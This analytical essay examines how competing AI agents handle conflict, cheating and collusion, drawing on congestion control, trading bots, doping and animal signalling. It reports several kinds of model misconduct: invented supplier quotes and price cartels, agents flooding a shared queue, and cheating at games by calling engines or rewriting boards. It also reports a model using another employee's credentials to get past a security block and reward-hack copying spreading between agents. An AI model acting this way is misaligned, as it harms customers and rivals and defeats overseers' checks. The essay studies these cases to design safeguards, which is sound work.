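The improvement in Claude models did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The model also invented a rival quote to pressure a supplier. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence of a decline, and the return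 of deception is clearer evidence.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 earned a record score on Vending-Bench, but that it also invented bids from suppliers, broke truces and left refund requests unanswered. According to TechFeed, which summarises press coverage, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in an Arena round in July. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and won the round with about $7,400, slightly more than Opus 5's $7,000. One round is not enough to show whether breaking agreements helps an agent make more money.

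Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training to restore business skills while keeping the model honest. In these reports it does not explain why the old conduct returned, but the record suggests that commercial toughness and restraint are hard to train together. A developer that wants both will probably have to reward how a model wins as well as the result.

### Slowing down when the network is full

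Internet programs have shared limited capacity for decades, mostly without a central authority. In October 1986, a connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards away, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Programs that received no reply were sending their data again, which added to the traffic and delayed the replies further. Van Jacobson (1988) described a remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*.

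Under this method, a program raises its sending rate by a small fixed amount as long as its data gets through. When data goes missing, which usually means the network is full, the program halves its rate. Suppose two programs share a link that can carry 100 units per second, and one sends 80 while the other sends 20. When the link overflows, they drop to 40 and 10. Both then grow by equal amounts until the next overflow, so the gap between them falls from 60 to 30, then to 15 and so on. They end up with nearly equal shares without exchanging a message.

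Congestion control combines restraint built into programs with a system rule. The network signals that it is full, but the programs have to slow themselves down, and one that never did could take most of a link's capacity. The arrangement has lasted largely because a few operating systems supply the software and most people never change it.

Newer software has strained this arrangement. In *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) studied BBR, a method Google developed. A single BBR connection could take about 40% of a link it shared with 16 conventional connections, when an equal share would have been about 6%. Network operators can prevent this by giving each sender its own queue, so a sender that floods the link mainly delays itself.

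### A queue without a rule

The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue showed what can happen without congestion control. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

Such a flood can be rational for each agent. Suppose the system gives each free place to whichever agent asks next. If ten agents each ask once a minute, each has a 10% chance of getting it. An agent that switches to 30 requests per second then gets more than 99% of the places. The others have to do the same, after which each is back at 10% and the system has 1,800 times as many requests to handle.

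A standard remedy is for a program to double its waiting time after every refusal. If it began with a wait of a thirtieth of a second, it would send 21 requests in the first 9.7 hours, while a program that kept asking at the original rate would send about a million. Real programs limit the wait so that they notice when the system is free again. But an agent that doubled its waits while the others kept flooding the queue would almost never get a place.

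The operator can remove the incentive to ask again by giving each agent a numbered ticket. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such procedures themselves, though it expects the result to depend on their prompts and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

Markets can end a race for speed in the same way. Anagnou and Salge report that the race among trading firms to react first would disappear if exchanges replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. Suppose an exchange collects orders for 100 milliseconds and then processes them together. A firm that is 3 milliseconds faster than its rival benefits only when news arrives in the last 3 milliseconds, which is 3% of the time. Otherwise both orders arrive before the auction and the firms compete on price.

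### From bidding wars to sealed bids

Trading bots on Ethereum, a public ledger for digital assets, have been through a change of this kind. A bot that notices a gap between two prices must get its trade onto the ledger before its rivals do. Pending trades used to be visible to everyone, and the one offering the highest fee usually went first. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) found in *Flash Boys 2.0* that bots repeatedly outbid one another for the same opportunity. A losing trade could fail but still take up space on the ledger and cost its owner a fee.

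In early 2021, an organisation called Flashbots opened a private channel to the miners, who at that time decided which trades to add to the ledger and in what order. Bots could send sealed bids through it, and a miner could include only the winning trade, so losing bids cost nothing and took up no space in the ledger. The losing bots did not need any built-in restraint, because the opportunity was gone once the ledger had recorded the winning trade.

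Weintraub, Torres and colleagues (2022) measured the results in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*. Miners with more than 99.9% of the network's computing power had joined, and more than 80% of this kind of profit-taking went through the channel. Large miners earned over twice as much as before, while the bots' share shrank. We would expect this if bots bid away most of the profit to win. The reform reduced waste from the bidding wars, but it also changed who got the money, which may explain why the miners adopted it so readily.

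Sealed bidding hides agents' current bids from each other but does not stop them from agreeing on bids beforehand. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated market in which language models submitted sealed bids and could use a chat channel. Their instructions told them to maximise profit and did not mention collusion. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the chat to form cartels and set minimum prices.

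Removing the chat may not be enough to stop collusion. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers kept colluding after the researchers removed every direct channel, matching one another's prices to the penny by reading the public price list. An operator could hide the list too, but then customers could not compare prices.

### What can be checked, and how far it reaches

A system rule is usually easier to check than an agent's habits. An operator can send a server repeated requests and confirm that it rejects them. To show with 95% confidence that an agent attacks its rivals in fewer than one conflict in a thousand, a tester would need to observe about 3,000 conflicts without an attack. Even then, the result applies to real use only if the agent behaves the same way there as in tests.

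Models can often tell a test from real use. In the Opus 4.8 system card, the UK AI Security Institute reports that the model, when asked, distinguished real usage from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. Anthropic found only modest changes in behavior when it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card is still more reassuring in places than its evidence supports, partly because the model can recognize tests and partly because the AI judges resemble the model they assess.

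The Arena gives a concrete reason for caution. TechFeed notes that only days before the reports of Opus 5's conduct in the simulation, Anthropic had said it had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. Both accounts could be accurate, since a broad set of tests may contain few situations where a model has to beat a rival.

A model's reasons for restraint also matter. Andon Labs observed that when Opus 4.8 declined to act unethically, it seemed to fear the consequences. Before turning down one cartel, it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Sonnet 4.5, had refused on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. A model restrained only by fear may act unethically when it expects no penalty, but a well-enforced system rule should still restrain it.

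Recognising that an action is wrong does not guarantee restraint either. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic describes a test in which a security block stopped Mythos 5 from completing a coding task. The model found another employee's access credentials, called their use "ethically questionable" in its private reasoning, and used them anyway. Running the model under an account that could not reach those credentials would have prevented this, regardless of its reasoning.

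Anderson points out that adding another model to watch for misconduct during training gives agents a reason to hide it better, or even to collude with one another to hide it from that model, if the misconduct still leads to high rewards. He also warns that training agents to resist exploitation could make them more committed to their goals and therefore harder for people to correct.

A trained habit has the advantage that it can stay with an agent in any setting, but the evidence on how well habits carry over is mixed. Opus 4.7's commercial training seems to have affected its honesty, although the training had a different purpose. But Opus 4.6's restraint in Touchent's nuclear tests did not carry over to the shared program.

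A system's rules apply only within that system. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide the settings where agents interact into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change permissions or queues by itself. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole. In the third, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority, so safety increasingly depends on collective action.

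The coding conflict belongs to the first tier. A single operator could have given each agent its own copy of the program and let only a human publish. The agents then could not have locked one another out, although someone would still have had to choose the language. Agents from rival companies that meet on the open internet have no shared operator, so their restraint has to come mainly from their training or from standards their developers share.

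Congestion control, which spread through the default settings of a few operating systems, suggests how that might work. Most AI agents likewise run on models from a small number of developers. If those developers trained their models to observe the same limits and to respond in the same way to a busy signal, their agents would follow a common rule even in places that nobody governs. But a developer whose agents competed slightly more aggressively would gain at the others' expense, as Google's connections did, so the developers would need some way to detect this and respond.

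## Cheating, disposable identities and harm to outsiders

Even if rules stop agents from attacking one another, an agent can still tamper with the contest itself. In 2025, researchers found that reasoning models asked to beat a chess engine sometimes interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. Some replaced the engine with a dummy program, according to *BAITBENCH* (2026). *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes models playing tic-tac-toe that planned to rewrite the board to give themselves two in a row, or to change the code so that a full board counted as a win for their side.

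### How often models cheat

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gave nine AI agents tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. In the board-game tasks, an agent plays chess or Go against another model from a favorable position, and a configuration file reveals the address of a strong game engine. Calling the engine counts as cheating. The table shows how often each agent did this, next to its average cheating score across ten kinds of task, which also include mathematics, writing and protein design.

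| Agent | Board games | Average of ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

An agent that plays one game honestly may still cheat in another contest. DeepSeek V4 Pro never called the game engine, but it cheated in every attempt at five other kinds of task. The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 50% of games when running in its developer's own software and in 94% in a general-purpose alternative.

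The trend on other tests is more encouraging. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating generally rose from one release to the next until it fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a company test of difficult and impossible tasks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. But Astra's score of 47% in the table shows that a model can respect that kind of boundary and still read another candidate's answers.

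The wording of a task can greatly affect how often agents cheat. In a separate chess test, Phan and colleagues asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. Astra cheated in 90% of games and Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed one sentence of the prompt to mention only "other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each figure comes from 20 games, but the drop for Astra is far too large to be chance. Agents seem more likely to cheat when they cannot win honestly, which is another reason to handicap a much stronger contestant.

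Stating the rules helps less reliably. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts lowered Astra's average score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%.

### Doping and the chance of getting caught

Sport shows how much cheating can escape detection. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, 0.5% of drug tests were positive at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and 3.6% at that year's Pan-Arab Games. From an anonymous survey at the same events, researchers estimated that 43.6% and 57.1% of athletes, respectively, had doped in the past year. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) used a second survey method and got much lower estimates of 21.2% and 10.6%.

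In the second method, athletes read five statements and report only how many are true. Four are about birthdays, and each is true for about half of all people, so they add 2 to the average answer. The fifth says that the athlete has doped. If the average answer is 2.2, about 20% of athletes must have doped, but nobody can tell which ones. The method depends on athletes following the instructions, and Petróczi and colleagues estimated that about 32% of those at the World Championships did not. All four estimates are higher than the share of positive tests, though the lowest is too imprecise to rule out a rate that low.

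*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 6.5% and 9.2% of 1,398 athletes surveyed admitted using something prohibited in the past year, depending on how the researchers counted inconsistent answers. The US anti-doping agency punished about 1% of the athletes it tested in 2021. The figures cover different years, but together they suggest that roughly one doper in eight gets caught.

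With odds like that, punishment has to be severe. If a cheat has a one-in-eight chance of being caught and loses the gain if caught, a further penalty of more than seven times the gain is needed to make cheating unprofitable. If the organisers catch half of all cheats, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. Organisers of contests between AI agents may be able to catch far more cheats than a drug-testing agency can, because software can log every move.

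### False badges

Some paper wasps expose cheats without any organiser. *Polistes dominulus* queens have black markings on their faces, and those with more broken patterns tend to be better fighters. In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) painted some queens to look stronger than they were, gave others a hormone that made them act more dominant, and did both to a third group. Each queen then spent two hours with an unfamiliar rival of similar weight.

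Across 81 trials, rivals attacked the queens that had only been falsely painted more than any others. Queens given only the hormone drew no extra attacks, but they often failed to settle who ranked higher. Queens given both the paint and the hormone had neither problem, because they acted as strong as they looked.

The rivals may have been acting in their own interest rather than enforcing a rule. A wasp that meets an opponent that looks strong but acts weak can gain rank by continuing to fight. Exposing a bluff can therefore benefit the wasp that does it, whereas an enforcer usually bears a loss for everyone else's benefit. Tibbetts and Izzo add that wasps tend to accept a badge when little is at stake and test it when the prize is valuable. AI agents could likewise accept a rival's claimed ability in a minor dispute but demand a demonstration before giving up an important server.

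Understating one's strength can also provoke attacks. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports an experiment on fish whose facial stripes signal aggression. Fish with artificially darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as untreated fish, and those with artificially pale stripes received 1.5 times as much.

This kind of policing has limits. The badge cannot work the same way everywhere, because many queens in Spain and Italy have plain yellow faces (Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues, 2011, *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*). Rivals also need some way to detect a false signal. A spider with a lead weight glued to its back can win a web because its opponent leaves before testing it in a fight.

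### Referees and measures

Most of the tampering with games was possible because the models had access to the board, the code or an engine. Some coding benchmarks have the same weakness, because they run their tests on files that the contestant controls. *Truthgate* (2026) proposes checking agents against a record they cannot edit. In *Game Arena* (2026), software outside the models stores the chess position and checks every move, and a model that repeatedly makes illegal moves loses. Each pair of models plays 40 games, and each model plays White in 20 of them to cancel out the advantage of moving first.

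When a contest needs judgement, the referee may be an AI model, and contestants may try to influence it. Phan and colleagues mention that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents had learned to address reviewers who did not appear in their instructions. A referee should therefore see the contestants' work but not messages addressed to the referee, as far as anyone can separate the two.

Even a good referee may not stop agents from copying a cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it, and agents could report the fault instead. When a shared record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer,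 which rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, and the cheat they saw was nearly always labelled as rejected.

These agents were teammates, and rivals would have more reason to copy a winning trick. So a referee should keep the details of a cheat from other contestants until someone has fixed the flaw. The referee also needs to get the first ruling right, because telling agents that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, while 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already included an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

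A contest can also be unfair without any tampering. In Anthropic's coding experiment, the Rust agent looked for a measure that would favor Rust. An operator could prevent this by choosing the measure before assigning the languages, when nobody knows which agent it will help.

If the dispute has already begun, each agent could propose a measure, and the agents could choose one at random. In the earlier example, fighting on gave each of the three agents a 20% chance of completing its task. Suppose each proposes a measure on which it would win 70% of the time and each rival 15%. The random choice then gives each agent a one-in-three chance, so all three should prefer it to fighting, even though they know whom each measure favors. The operator would still have to exclude measures unrelated to what the users want.

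Keeping the measure secret is a poor substitute. In one of Phan and colleagues' tests, a drawing competition, agents could find the path to the hidden judging criteria, and Fable 5.1 cheated in 90% of its attempts.

### Names that agents can discard

A penalty deters a cheat only if the cheat can't come back under another name. Some animals can recognise individual opponents. According to *Seeing life in the teeming world*, *Polistes fuscatus*, another paper wasp, learns the faces of other wasps, which helps it avoid fighting the same rivals again.

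AI agents have no such fixed face. Anthropic notes that people can copy or repurpose an agent at will, and that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose". More than one agent may also use the same account. Anderson describes copies of Mythos 5 in separate test runs using accounts that other agents had created on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Suppose an agent gains 3 by breaking a truce, after which nobody will deal with it. If it can get a new name for free, it loses nothing, so other agents have reason to distrust every newcomer. They might offer newcomers worse terms, so that each newcomer loses 0.2 in each of its first 20 deals. An agent that breaks the truce and starts again would then lose 4, which is more than it gained. But every honest newcomer would also lose 4. A refundable deposit of 4 would deter cheating equally well, and an honest agent would lose only the use of the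 money while the operator held it.

A principal can also use extra names to win contests. If a server goes to the winner of a random draw, a principal that enters nine agents against a rival's one will get it 90% of the time. The advantage may be larger in an open fight, because under Lanchester's model, doubling the number of fighters that can attack at once quadruples their power. A few added agents can also change a group's rules. In some of the naming games, a stubborn minority of 2% overturned a convention. Draws and votes should therefore count principals instead of agents.

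### Who answers for an agent

An operator can't count principals without knowing who they are. Reid and colleagues write that controls for multi-agent systems depend on infrastructure that is still missing, including standards for agent identity.

An identity standard would have to specify what a bad record attaches to. If it attaches to one copy of an agent, a restart erases it. If it attaches to the model, customers whose agents behaved well suffer for the behavior of other customers' agents. A record attached to the principal survives restarts and affects someone with something to lose. A registrar could verify the principal's identity and issue a digital certificate, which the agent would use to sign its promises.

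The certificate would identify who is responsible for an agent without guaranteeing how the agent behaves. Its value depends on what happens to the principal after a breach. Suppose sabotage gains a principal 5 and does 20 of damage to a rival. If the principal has to pay for the damage whenever someone traces the attack, sabotage is unprofitable if the chance of tracing it exceeds 25%. However, a principal could run each agent through a separate company with only 4 in assets. That company could never pay more than 4, so sabotage would remain profitable even if the rival traced every attack. An operator can prevent this by requiring insurance or a deposit.

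Anti-doping rules generally hold athletes responsible for any banned substance in their bodies, even if they took it unknowingly. Under a similar rule for AI agents, victims would not have to prove what a principal intended, which could be impossible when nobody told the agent to attack. But the rule would be harsh on a user who gave an ordinary instruction to a model that tends to use any means to win. Developers control the training and operators control the permissions, so there is a good case for making them share the liability.

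### When copies fail together

Copies of one model may all break a truce at the same moment. Something similar happened in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. The copies betrayed one another together, and their total rewards fell sharply.

Copies should have less reason than strangers to betray one another. In Axelrod's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns 5 points for betraying a restrained partner and 3 if both show restraint, but only 1 if both betray. An agent that expects its copies to act as it does would therefore expect 3 points from restraint and 1 from betrayal.

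Suppose ten agents each have a 5% chance of breaking a truce on any given day. If their chances are independent, at least one breaks it on about 40% of days, but all ten almost never do so together. If they all respond to the same trigger, the truce holds on 95% of days and collapses completely on the others. Retaliation can deal with a single breach, but it does little when everyone is already attacking. The Enga's limit on guns took time to collapse after a few young men broke it, whereas identical agents might abandon a limit all at once.

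Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Something in a shared environment could affect every agent that encounters it, or misconduct could spread from one agent to the next. Vaid tested the second possibility in 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same model. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round.

On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% after three rounds. No agent cheated on a second problem.

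Mixing models can make a shared failure less likely. In Vaid's smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so agents running it might interrupt a cheat that other models would pass along. The same reasoning applies to referees, and Anderson recommends that monitors always run a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. A mixed group may find it harder to agree on a truce, but the truce should be less likely to collapse all at once.

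### When a truce becomes a cartel

Agents that keep a truce perfectly can still harm people outside it. In its pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents act as rival sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. All paid the same wholesale price of 10. In theory, customers in such a game buy from the cheapest seller, so the sellers should undercut one another until prices are close to 10.

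The talks that led to minimum prices by the third round began in the first, when one agent wrote in a private channel that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which part of the market.

Without such a channel, the sellers still matched one another's prices. A shared price that stayed well above 10 would be evidence of collusion. Equal prices alone would not prove it, because honest competitors with equal costs would also end up charging the same. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but gives no figures for the prices.

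The threat that sustains a truce can also sustain a cartel. Suppose five sellers, each with a cost of 10 per sale, charge 15 and divide 100 customers equally, so each earns 100 per round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 wins every customer and earns 499 that round. If the others then cut their prices to 10 permanently, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price at 15 is more profitable when the chance of another round is above about 80%. The threshold is about 67% with three sellers and 88% with eight, so larger cartels should be harder to maintain. But similar agents may need less persuading to keep prices high, and Anthropic warns that competition can disappear when all the agents in a market behave alike.

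The sellers in this example avoid a price war, and their customers pay 500 more per round than they would at a price of 10. Competition law in many countries bans agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, even when sellers make them to end a ruinous price war. Matching a public price without an agreement is often legal, which makes the second version of the game harder to police.

### What a losing agent owes its user

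A truce can also fail the people the agents work for, as when the losers of the coding tournament dropped their users' instructions. Still, an agent should not follow every instruction to the letter. Anthropic gives the example of a person who asks an agent to buy new shoes and expects it to consider their size and budget without being told. Likewise, someone who asks for a program in Go presumably doesn't want the agent to plant malicious code to get it.

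But an agent can stop the sabotage without abandoning the task. The Go agent could have left the shared machine to the winner, finished the Go version in a separate copy and told its user what had happened. The user could then have decided whether to keep the copy, accept the Rust version or discuss the conflict with the other users.

A reasonable rule would let an agent stop fighting on its own authority but require its user's approval to give up the goal. Users could approve in advance by accepting the rules of a shared system, as teams do when they join a league. Requiring approval would slow some settlements, but it would protect a user whose agent is too easily persuaded. Anderson wants agents to pursue their assigned goals rather than adopt a group's, but not so eagerly that they take extreme action.

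### Separating sabotage from useful competition

One way to help tell an acceptable truce from a cartel is to ask what would happen if one rival alone kept doing what the agreement forbids. If customers or other outsiders would benefit, the agreement restricts useful competition. If the act would hurt the other rivals without helping anyone outside, the agreement restricts sabotage.

| What the rivals agree not to do | If one of them did it anyway | What the agreement restricts |
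|---|---|---|
| Delete one another's files | Customers would lose services | Sabotage |
| Post false reviews of one another | Customers would be misled | Sabotage |
| Flood a shared queue | Other users would wait longer | Sabotage |
| Charge less than 15 | Customers would pay less | Useful competition |
| Serve one another's customers | Customers would have more choice | Useful competition |
| Release a better product | Customers could buy it | Useful competition |

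The same agreement can limit conflict between competitors and harm outsiders. If two sellers promise to stop crashing each other's websites and to charge at least 15, the operator should allow the first promise and cancel the second.

By this test, a count of broken agreements is a poor measure of misconduct unless we know what the agents had agreed to do. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in one round of Vending-Bench Arena, but an agent that breaks an agreement to keep prices high helps its customers.

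Some acts are harder to classify. A seller that charges less than its own costs helps customers at first, but they may pay more later if its rivals go out of business. Two agents might also agree to limit their output and describe this as a way to reduce congestion. Rivals benefit from a lenient reading in such cases, so someone else, such as the operator or a regulator, should apply the test. Agents would have to record their agreements where whoever applies the test could read them, but rivals could not use them to match prices.

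When sellers match prices without communicating, there is no agreement to examine, so the operator would have to look at the results. If sellers of identical products all have costs of 10 but charge 15, the operator could admit sellers that run other models and see whether the price falls.
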